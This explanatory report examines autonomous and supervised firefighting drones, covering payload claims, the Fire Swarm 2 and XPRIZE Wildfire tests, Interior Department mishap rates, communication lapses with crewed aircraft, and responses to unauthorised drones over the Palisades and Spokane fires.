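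The fire chief, Dan Munsey, wants to stop 90% of fires before they exceed 10 square feet. A round fire of that size has a radius of 54 centimetres. Seneca says the drones can respond within five to ten minutes of detection. Even with instant detection and a five-minute response, a fire would have to spread no faster than 11 centimetres a minute to stay within the target. Some smouldering fires started by lightning might stay that small, but a fire in dry grass on a windy day would not. The department has published no results to test the target against.

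### How much the drones carry

Zander gives the payload of five Seneca drones as 500 to 1,000 gallons, or roughly 100 to 200 gallons per drone. Ryan and Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload* both give more than 500 gallons for the whole team, although the article's headline could be misread as 500 gallons per drone.

Those are gallons of finished foam, which is mostly air. A hundred gallons of water would weigh about 830 pounds (380 kilograms). If, for illustration, the foam expands to ten times the volume of its liquid, a drone credited with 100 gallons of foam carries 10 gallons of liquid, weighing about 83 pounds (38 kilograms), and the whole team carries 50 to 100 gallons of liquid. Foam clings to fuel and makes better use of its water, so volume alone is not enough to compare the drones with a helicopter's bucket. Still,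 a fire manager who read "500 gallons" as water would expect far too much.

### Fire Swarm 2

Operation Fire Swarm 2 took place near Fort Worth, Texas, in early August 2025. The organisers simulated the wildfire because a real one would have been dangerous in the summer heat. In the scenario, an incident commander planned the response and the team gave the software the fire's approximate position. Autonomous drones searched the area, while a scheduling program worked out routes between the fire and nearby ponds. The search drones sent updated positions directly to the aircraft that were supposed to drop water.

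In the exercise, a crewed helicopter carrying the coordination software stood in for water-dropping drones, and a simulated helicopter replaced a second one that had broken down. No water was actually dropped. The aircraft flew about five missions in two and a half days.

Magill reports that the software kept the aircraft apart on their way to and from the ponds, and that operators could enter weather problems and airspace closures. This could help a supervisor, because closing one area would reroute every aircraft in the plan without five separate commands. But a closure takes effect only after the software has replanned and delivered the new routes, and Magill doesn't report how long that takes. The helicopter's crew could also see other aircraft and talk on the radio, so the exercise tested planning and communication much more than control of a team of uncrewed water-dropping aircraft.

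### The XPRIZE Wildfire finals

The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions, held the most demanding test of the group near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. The rules required a team to detect a high-risk fire and put it out completely within ten minutes of ignition, according to a September announcement reprinted by MyRadar (2026), one of the competition's award winners. The fire could be anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres, and the team was not allowed to disturb decoy fires. Teams kept watch for eight hours, during which the organisers could set up to three controlled fires. People were not supposed to intervene in the response.

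The three finalists used different chains of sensors and drones:

- Anduril, an American defence company, combined a heat-sensing tower with aircraft that searched from above. After its software confirmed a fire, it sent the nearest suppression drone to check the position and drop balls of fire retardant.
- Dryad Networks used solar-powered sensors that detect gases from smouldering wood. One drone located the fire with an infrared camera, and another carried water to it. EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) puts the number of ground sensors at 170.
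- AURA Foresight, a joint British and Australian team, mounted cameras on raised platforms and calculated the fire's position from the direction of the smoke. A small DJI drone then distinguished the fire from the decoys, and larger DJI drones carried the suppressant.

All three passed the detection part, according to EcoPortal. Two attacked a fire with their drones, but none put one out within the time limit, so nobody won the grand prize. Anduril received $1.2 million for its overall result and $1 million for detection. Dryad received $800,000 and AURA Foresight $500,000.

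The result supports using drones to find and confirm small fires without a person steering them, but gives much weaker support for letting them fight fires alone. A drone that drops its load in the right place has still failed if the fire keeps burning, and the crew that follows will find a larger fire than the software first reported.

Human approval would use little of the ten-minute limit compared with the flight. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of almost 18 kilometres, so a drone flying from the centre to the edge in ten minutes would have to average about 30 metres a second, with no time left to detect the fire or put it out. A 30-second decision would take 5% of the ten minutes. It need not delay the drone at all if the person examines the picture during the flight and approves only the drop. Decisions would start to queue if there were several fires at once, but the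 need for speed is a poor reason to remove human approval from the response to a single fire.

Conditions at the test site were also easier to control than at most wildfires. The site was remote and thinly populated, and specialists from the University of Alaska Fairbanks managed the surrounding airspace. XPRIZE reports no helicopters or airtankers working on the same fires.

### Speed, night flying and the doubts

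Fire agencies want these systems mainly to reach fires while they are small. Fisher would like to send drones to remote lightning strikes before firefighters can get there. Stuart Landesberg, Seneca's founder, told Zander that his drones would not replace airtankers on big fires, and according to XPRIZE's description of Dryad's system, a drone cannot put out an established fire.

The other attraction is flying at night. Keven Gambold, whose company managed Fire Swarm 2, wants crewed aircraft to fight a fire by day and drones to take over for about eight hours after dark. Fires are often calmer then, when the air is cooler and damper and the wind usually drops, so a small load can achieve more. A supervisor would also have fewer interruptions with few crewed aircraft overhead, which makes the higher fan-out figures more believable.

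The best early use of several drones may be routine water hauling. FireSwarm Solutions, a Canadian company with no stated part in the Texas exercise, told Forrest that it would start by having drones carry water in a chain from a lake to a portable tank. The heavy-lift drone it was working with carries about 90 US gallons (340 litres) and flies for up to two hours. If five of them each made a round trip every ten minutes, they would deliver about 2,700 gallons an hour. Because they would repeat the same route and drop into a tank instead of onto a fire, a supervisor could predict where each drone would be and would have fewer difficult decisions to make.

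Britton Coulson, president of the aerial firefighting company Coulson Aviation USA, objects to adding autonomous aircraft to the low-level traffic over a fire. He told Forrest that his crews could not safely share airspace and water sources with an autonomous Black Hawk that flew its own patterns without communicating. He also doubits that small loads help firefighters much, and says no agency has ever asked him to replace one large S-61 helicopter with 14 small R22s. Coulson's company sells crewed flights and could lose business to autonomous aircraft, but his point about communication fits the rules for every other aircraft on a fire. A team of drones would need someone who answers the radio for all of them and can carry out an instruction immediately.

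The cost is uncertain as well. Aspen expects to pay about $2.5 million over five years, or $500,000 a year, all from private donors. Landesberg says his drones come close to a helicopter's performance at a hundredth of the cost. At that ratio, a comparable helicopter service would cost about $50 million a year, so he is probably comparing something narrower than the whole programme. Paul Spring, who runs a helicopter company in Alberta that also flies drones, warned Forrest that a drone might be worth little after three years, while helicopters from the 1960s and 1970s are still flying.

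Joe Stutler, a firefighter for nearly 60 years and a former incident commander, hopes drones will reduce the risk to flight crews and would try Seneca's if he had access. But he told Zander "I haven't seen any results", and he has rarely seen even a 3,000-gallon water drop put out a fire. Firefighters still have to reach the burning ground on foot, so a drone's spray could land among them.

Handing the airspace back in the morning would be the hardest part of Gambold's plan for one supervisor to manage several drones. Before the first helicopter takes off, the drone pilot has to account for all five drones, including any that have lost their link or landed away from base. Only then can the pilot safely report that the drones are down.

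## The safety record

The Interior Department lost three of its own drones in 7,993 flights in fiscal 2025, which its Office of Aviation Services reports as 3.75 mishaps per 10,000 flights. From fiscal 2021 to 2025, the office counted 20 mishaps in 25,394 flights, or 7.88 per 10,000. These drones were authorised, and each had a pilot responsible for it. Private drones that stray over fires have a separate record, which includes a collision with a firefighting aeroplane.

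### What counts as a mishap

The department's mishap count combines accidents, incidents that could have become accidents, and lost aircraft. All three drone mishaps in 2025 were lost aircraft, and the department reported no drone accidents.

"Accident" has a narrow meaning here. Under federal rules, a crewed aircraft has an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged. For a drone, damage alone counts only if the aircraft holds an airworthiness certificate, an official finding that it is fit to fly. Small drones usually fly without one, so a drone destroyed in a fire may not count as an accident if nobody is seriously hurt or killed. The department's only crewed accident in 2025 injured nobody, but it counted because of the damage, which cost $400,000.

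The 2025 drone figures are preliminary. If a late report added a fourth loss, the rate would rise from 3.75 to 5 per 10,000.

The figures also cover every kind of mission, so the rate for fire flights alone might be quite different. If, for example, 1,600 of the flights were over fires and two of the three losses happened on those flights, the rate for fire flights would be 12.5 per 10,000, more than three times the published rate.

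### Whether flying became safer

The department's drone mishap rate fell from 8.05 per 10,000 flights in fiscal 2024 to 3.75 in fiscal 2025. There were five mishaps in 6,211 flights in 2024 and three mishaps in 2025, so the fall could easily be chance. If the risk per flight had been the same in both years, the eight mishaps would on average have split into 3.5 in 2024 and 4.5 in 2025. Chance alone would have put three or fewer in 2025 about 24% of the time.

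The last column of the table gives the range of underlying rates consistent with each count, using a standard 95% interval for rare events. The first row is the five-year total minus the two later years.

| Fiscal years | Mishaps | Flights | Mishaps per 10,000 flights | Plausible underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 12 | 11,190 | 10.7 | 5.5–18.7 |
| 2024 | 5 | 6,211 | 8.05 | 2.6–18.8 |
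| 2025 | 3 | 7,993 | 3.75 | 0.8–11.0 |
| 2021–2025 | 20 | 25,394 | 7.88 | 4.8–12.2 |

Combining 2024 and 2025 slightly strengthens the evidence for an improvement. But if the risk had stayed constant for all five years, there would still be about an 11% chance of eight or fewer of the 20 mishaps falling in those two years.

The Skydio X10 made 61% of the department's flights in 2025, which could plausibly explain a real improvement. But the department does not break down its losses by model, so its figures do not show whether the X10 crashes less often than the drones it replaced.

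### Comparison with crewed aircraft

The department's five-year mishap rate for crewed aircraft is 4.88 per 100,000 flight hours. This can't be compared directly with the drones' rate of 7.88 per 10,000 flights because the units differ.

If each drone flight lasted 15 minutes, close to the Forest Service's average of 16, the department's 25,394 flights totaled about 6,350 hours. Twenty mishaps in that time is roughly 315 per 100,000 hours, about 65 times the crewed rate.

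The ratio measures how often the machines fail or crash. It is a poor measure of danger to people because every drone mishap in 2025 destroyed a machine with nobody aboard, while a crewed mishap can kill a whole crew.

A mishap rate for drones leaves out the crewed flights they replace, so it would be more useful to compare drones and helicopters doing the same job. In fiscal 2024, the U.S. Forest Service used drones instead of a helicopter on 118 prescribed burns in its southern region. Losing a drone on one of those burns might still have been better than flying a helicopter crew low over all 118.

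### A pilot who regained control too briefly

A pilot can have a working control link and still fail to save the drone. The Department of the Interior's *Preventing Channelized Attention* (2025) describes one such case, in which a Freefly Alta X repeatedly lost its link while returning from a fire reconnaissance flight. The pilot concentrated on fixing the link and did not check the drone's position or altitude.

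The pilot then regained control but kept troubleshooting and did not order a climb. The drone was gradually descending, which its camera picture and altitude data would have shown. It also had automation that could have helped, but the pilot used none of these. The link failed again and the drone hit the ground.

According to the bulletin, pausing briefly to check the altitude data could have revealed why the link kept failing and prevented the crash. The drone was probably sinking behind terrain that blocked its signal. If so, climbing would have moved it away from the ground and restored the link.

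The Department of the Interior compares this with the 1972 crash of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Its crew were preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that someone had accidentally disengaged the autopilot. A second person could help a drone pilot avoid the same mistake by reading out the altitude while the pilot works on the link.

### Faults that no pilot can correct

Sometimes an override is impossible because the aircraft has failed. Skydio (2025) warned that the X10's flight control system could stop responding, which would cut power to the motors and make the drone fall. The company estimated that this happened about once in 55,600 flights. In April 2026 it said a software update should make such failures less likely, but that it was still looking for the cause.

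At that rate, if the department kept making 4,868 X10 flights a year, as it did in 2025, it would have one such crash about every 11 years. This fault could explain only a small part of the department's losses.

Handheld radios, which can cut the X10's link if held too close, can also damage its controller. Skydio (2025) told customers in August 2025 that radios had disabled a small number of controllers. The U.S. Department of the Interior issued its own warning almost nine months later, noting that the damage could be permanent. Skydio was developing better shielding and an on-screen warning. The fault does not affect X10s that people fly remotely through a web browser.

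The Department of the Interior's list of *DOI & Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletins* includes earlier warnings about Parrot Anafi propeller blades, defective Matrice 600 batteries and Alta X landing gear that came off in flight. The warnings show that these faults were serious enough to publicise, but not how many drones they brought down.

### Forest Service and contractor drones

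In fiscal 2024, U.S. Forest Service pilots logged problems on 365 of 16,898 flights, or about 2%. The agency counts everything from a crash to a faulty camera as a problem and does not report crashes separately. Most problems involved equipment, and a few involved weather or site conditions. If the agency had lost drones at the Interior Department's five-year rate, about 13 of the 365 problems would have been losses.

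At the end of that year, 73% of the Forest Service's trained drone pilots had completed their required practice of three take-offs and landings every three months. The rest were not necessarily flying on fires.

The Interior Department's safety report lists zero contractor drone flights. The department does hire contractors to fly drones over fires, so this is probably a gap in the data. As a result, its mishap rate leaves out most of the large drones.

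The rate for small drones is a poor substitute for a large-drone rate. A large drone flies for much longer, so each flight gives the link or the engine more time to fail. It is also heavier and could do more damage in a crash. The Interior Department's rate also should not be applied to state or foreign fleets that fly other models under other rules.

### What SAFECOM reports can show

SAFECOM reports can cover safety problems that caused no damage. Interior Department policy forbids using these reports to punish anyone. Federal, state and cooperating agencies filed 1,336 of them in fiscal 2025, 10% more than the year before.

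Interior Department bureaus filed 35 reports about drones, or one for every 228 flights and about 12 for every lost drone, according to a table from the department's Office of Aviation Services. The National Park Service filed 0.84 reports per 100 drone flights, and the Fish and Wildlife Service filed 0.12.

The Park Service's pilots may simply report more, so its drone flights are not necessarily seven times as dangerous. In the department's crewed flying, a higher reporting rate does not always mean a worse accident record. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which oversees offshore energy, filed 43.56 reports per 1,000 flight hours, far more than any other bureau, but has gone 51 years without an accident. The Fish and Wildlife Service filed 2.15 and has gone one year without one.

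The numbers are also uncertain. The table lists nine drone reports from the Bureau of Land Management, but according to the bureau's page in the same publication, drones accounted for 12% of its 165 reports, or about 20. The higher figure would more than double the bureau's reporting rate.

SAFECOM is more useful for finding recurring problems than for calculating how often they occur. In 2025, it helped agencies identify poor communication between drone crews and the people managing other aircraft.

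### The 2025 pause over poor communication

On 30 July 2025, the Interior Department and the Forest Service issued a bulletin about drone crews that were not communicating properly with helibases, dispatchers and crewed aircraft. The Department of the Interior's *Pacific Northwest (Region 6) UAS Modules to field test ground-based AFF units* (2025) describes a trend of communication failures and late reporting. These problems, along with delays in notifying people about aircraft, had led the Eastern Region to call a "tactical pause".

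The bulletin does not give the length of the pause or the number of drones it affected. If the pause applied to the Forest Service's Eastern Region, it probably stopped few fire flights, because that region had only six qualified incident drone pilots at the end of fiscal 2024.

The bulletin cites four SAFECOM reports (24-1000, 24-1039, 25-0468 and 25-0524), whose numbers show that the problem lasted into a second year. It does not describe what happened, so it is unclear whether any drone came close to another aircraft.

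A communication failure of this kind can mean that no one attempts an override, because a drone pilot who does not know that a helicopter is coming has no reason to land. In the earlier example of a helicopter that calls from 12 nautical miles away, the drone pilot would have no margin left if they heard about it two and a half minutes late.

The Forest Service's Pacific Northwest drone programme responded with a trial of Automated Flight Following, the tracking system that dispatchers already use for crewed aircraft. The programme's drone crews on fires in the region were to receive ground-based units so that dispatchers and helibase staff could see drone activity in real time. The agencies planned to write procedures for using the units and to continue the trial until they had enough feedback.

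A unit on the ground presumably shows the crew's position rather than the drone's. That would still help a helibase, because a small drone is usually within a few miles of its crew. But it would not show the drone's altitude or whether the drone had moved when ordered to.

The bulletin also gives crews and managers some immediate advice:

- Drone crews should brief helibase and dispatch staff in person or by radio whenever they can. The agencies still prefer this to tracking.
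- Where a fire has several linked helibases, or the helibase is not following flights, drone crews must get aircraft notifications from dispatch and make sure everyone concerned receives them.
- Teams managing complex fires should consider adding a qualified drone leader to take over some of the coordination.

The agencies did not blame any one group for the communication gaps and described early coordination as a shared responsibility. This is reasonable because a notice can fail at the helibase, at dispatch or with the drone crew. Sharing the responsibility also means that each group needs to know which of them gives the notice.

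The trial's results are unclear. The National Interagency Fire Center's page for drone pilots, updated on 6 August 2026, lists no result or procedure from it. The page describes an app in which crews file flight notifications and update their assignment dates. This helps managers track which crew is on which fire, but it would not tell a helicopter pilot whether a drone was in the air. The U.S. Forest Service's *Aviation Lessons Learned* lists a fiscal 2026 bulletin called "Shared Situational Awareness Between UAS and Crewed Aircraft", so the agencies were still dealing with the problem after the trial began.

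### Overrides are missing from the records

None of these datasets records how often people override a drone, how long an override takes or how often it fails. If an aerial supervisor orders a drone to land and it lands three minutes late, the delay may appear in a SAFECOM report, if somebody files one. A mishap count would include the event only if it led to a loss, an accident or a serious incident. The Alta X that hit the ground after its pilot briefly regained control would count only as one lost aircraft.

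No drone accidents occurred in 2025, but the underlying accident rate could plausibly be as high as one in about 2,700 flights. This limit comes from a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of flights without an accident, in this case 7,993.

The evidence on overrides would be weaker still because most flights probably never need one. If supervisors ordered a drone to move or land on one flight in 100, they would have given about 80 such orders in the year. Even if all 80 had worked, the true failure rate could be nearly 4%.

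Agencies could measure this without much new equipment. For each order, they would need to know when the supervisor gave it, when the pilot entered the command, when the drone was clear, and how far away the nearest crewed aircraft was. Drones and their control apps already record much of what happens in flight, and the National Interagency Fire Center has guides that show pilots how to export this data and view flight logs. The main thing missing is the time of the radio call, which a crew member could write down or a recorder could capture.

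Recording successful overrides would also help. Without those records, an agency might learn about five late landings in a season but not know whether they came from 50 orders to land or 5,000.

### Responding to an unauthorised drone

When a private drone appears over a fire, firefighters follow NWCG's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Intrusion Protocol for Wildland Firefighters* (2024). If an aerial supervisor is overhead, the main steps are:

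1. Whoever sees the drone gives the supervisor the time and its location, altitude and direction, along with anything known about its operator.
2. The supervisor moves the incident's aircraft away from the area and tells dispatchers what will happen next.
3. The incident asks for police help, and someone informs the incident commander.
4. Aircraft on their way to the fire divert if necessary.
5. If anyone finds the operator, they pass the details to the police.
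6. Air operations resume when it is safe.
7. The incident commander or a delegate reports the drone through SAFECOM and to the FAA.

If no supervisor is flying overhead, whoever sees the drone warns the pilots directly and notifies the incident commander and dispatchers. The dispatch centre also tells the nearest air traffic control centre.

The drone may be flying legally if the FAA has not yet closed the airspace. Firefighters who meet the operator should therefore first ask them to stop, and call the police if they refuse.

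Under the protocol, the crews of fire aircraft are to put flight safety ahead of looking for the drone's operator. DroneXL (2026) reports that a helicopter pilot in British Columbia stopped fighting a fire to chase a drone over Okanagan Lake. The drone's operator was fined 5,000 Canadian dollars. The chase may have helped to identify him, but it also took the helicopter away from the fire and closer to the drone.

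Sources differ on how much flying has to stop when someone sees an unauthorised drone. Avitt writes that fire managers must close the airspace to all aircraft supporting the firefighting effort. The protocol lets the supervisor keep aircraft away from just the affected area, which could allow work to continue on the far side of a large fire.

It is also hard to know when to restart. The protocol sets no waiting time. Two airmen who nearly hit a drone in Southern California told Avitt that such encounters can pause operations for up to 15 minutes. But a drone that has disappeared may only be behind smoke, and its battery may outlast the pause.

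When a private drone flies over a wildfire without authorisation, agency drones have to leave along with crewed aircraft, so commanders can lose their heat maps as well as their water drops. After several such flights over an Oregon fire in 2026, Don Ferguson, a spokesman for the team managing it, told DroneLife that both the team's drones and its crewed aircraft had to get out of the way.

### The Super Scooper collision

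On 9 January 2025, a small private drone collided with a Super Scooper over the Palisades Fire near Malibu, California. A Super Scooper is an aeroplane that refills its tanks by skimming across open water. The collision made a 3-by-6-inch (8-by-15-centimetre) hole in the aeroplane's left wing, but the crew landed safely.

DroneXL (2026) reports that the operator's lawyers cited the failure of the drone's geofence as a mitigating factor. DJI, which made the drone, has promoted geofencing as a safety feature, but the software did not stop the drone from entering the closed airspace.

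A geofence can enforce a fire restriction only if the drone or its app has received the boundary, which may have been set just hours earlier. The crew of a Super Scooper water bomber cannot check the software on someone else's drone.

Flying a drone in the restricted airspace around a wildfire is a federal crime in the United States. It carries a prison sentence of up to 12 months and a civil penalty of up to $20,000.

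The collision shows what a small drone can do to an aeroplane, though it is not evidence of how often supervised drones fail. An agency drone such as the Alta X could do more damage, because it can carry 35 pounds (16 kilograms) and a heavier object hits with more energy at the same speed.

After the collision, the FBI joined the Los Angeles County fire and sheriff's departments in a task force to find unauthorised drones. Lyndsay Johnson, an aviation safety official at the Forest Service, told Avitt that the equipment detects a drone as soon as someone turns it on and locates its operator. Police and FBI agents then go to the operator. In one day at the Palisades and Eaton fires, the team made 49 detections and intercepts.

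### The Spokane groundings

In August 2026, wildfires around Spokane, Washington, destroyed about 800 buildings and forced tens of thousands of people to evacuate. The FAA closed five areas of airspace from the ground to 7,000 feet above sea level. Magill (2026) reports in *Inside the Counter-UAS Response to Drone Flights Over Spokane Wildfires* that an FBI task force detected 26 unauthorised drones there on 2 August and 13 more the next day.

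The official controlling the firefighting aircraft decided it had become too dangerous to fly and grounded them for more than an hour. Phil Randolph of the FBI told Magill it was hard to know whether the missed flights would have saved another neighbourhood.

The team detected the first 26 drones in seven hours. If each drone had grounded all aircraft for 15 minutes, they would have been on the ground for six and a half of those hours. The reported grounding was much shorter, so aircraft must have kept flying during many of the detections. Some drones may have been far from the aircraft, and the pauses may have overlapped.

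Doug Hicks, a sheriff's deputy on the task force, said its equipment breaks the link between a drone and its controller and shows where the pilot is. Officers then go to the pilot and have the drone brought down. They do not shoot at drones, partly because a falling drone could injure someone or its battery could start a fire.

Cutting the link to a drone has risks because it triggers its lost-link response, and the task force would not know how the owner had set that response. The aerial supervisor should therefore know before officers use this equipment. The officers would also have to avoid cutting the link to an authorised drone nearby, particularly one of the same model or on the same radio band.

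Officers made no arrests but referred the pilots to the FAA. According to Randolph, some were residents who wanted to see whether the fire had reached their neighbourhoods, and others probably wanted dramatic pictures for social media. If fire agencies quickly published their own aerial images, worried residents might have less reason to fly.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts for 2025 differ by a factor of four. Avitt reports 218 drone sightings over active wildfires, while the Department of the Interior's *No Drone Zone Near Wildfires* (2026) reports 53 unauthorised incursions. Counts for 2026 also differ. Wyoming Public Media reported that officials had logged 19 incursions by 20 July, and DroneLife gave a Forest Service count of 67 by late August.

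| Period | Count | Counted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 218 | Forest Service | Sightings over active wildfires |
| 2025 | 53 | Interior Department | Unauthorised incursions during wildfires |
| 2026, to 20 July | 19 | Federal fire officials | Incursions, in the series that gives 53 for 2025 |
| 2–3 August 2026 | 39 | FBI task force | Drones detected in closed airspace around Spokane |
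| 2026, to late August | 67 | Forest Service | Incursions at wildfires |

The Los Angeles fires account for most of the 2025 gap. The Forest Service's 218 sightings include 184 at the Palisades and Eaton fires, leaving 34 for the rest of the country. The Interior Department's total exceeds 34, so it must include some events in Los Angeles or some that the Forest Service did not count.

Sightings and incursions are also counted differently. If two pilots see the same drone, an agency might record two sightings but only one incursion. The Interior Department counts the most serious incursions separately. Of its 53 incursions, 44 directly interfered with firefighting aircraft or threatened to.

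The 2026 figures are easier to reconcile because they cover different periods. The total rose by 48 between the July and August counts. The 39 drones at Spokane could explain most of that rise if the Forest Service counted each detection as an incursion.

The problem appears to be growing, based on both agencies' figures. Interior's count rose from 23 in 2021 to 53 in 2025, although the 2021 figure may not cover a full year. The Forest Service's 34 sightings outside Los Angeles are nearly double the earlier average of about 18 a year, calculated from a total of 125 over seven years.

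Better detection probably explains part of the increase. Task forces with specialised equipment searched for drones in Los Angeles and Spokane, while detection at many other fires depends on someone happening to see one. Johnson suspects that more intrusions occur than are reported. In December 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill that would require the FAA to study how unauthorised drones interfere with wildfire operations, according to DroneLife.

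### Detecting drones at more fires

In 2026, the US Wildland Fire Service was looking for fires where it could test portable drone detectors. The National Interagency Fire Center describes the detector as a battery-powered unit on a tripod that connects to the internet by satellite. It should locate a drone and its operator, and a built-in receiver picks up position broadcasts from crewed aircraft.

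One unit has an expected range of 4 to 5 miles, depending on terrain, vegetation and radio interference. Even over flat ground, it would cover only about 25% to 40% of the area within the Fire Traffic Area's 7-nautical-mile ring. Crews would need several units to watch the whole area, and they plan to concentrate on places where houses border wild land.

Brad Koeckeritz, who heads the service's drone division, also wants a faster way to use Remote ID, the identification signal that drones broadcast, to find operators and send their details to the police. The delay in bringing down an unauthorised drone includes the time an officer takes to reach its operator.
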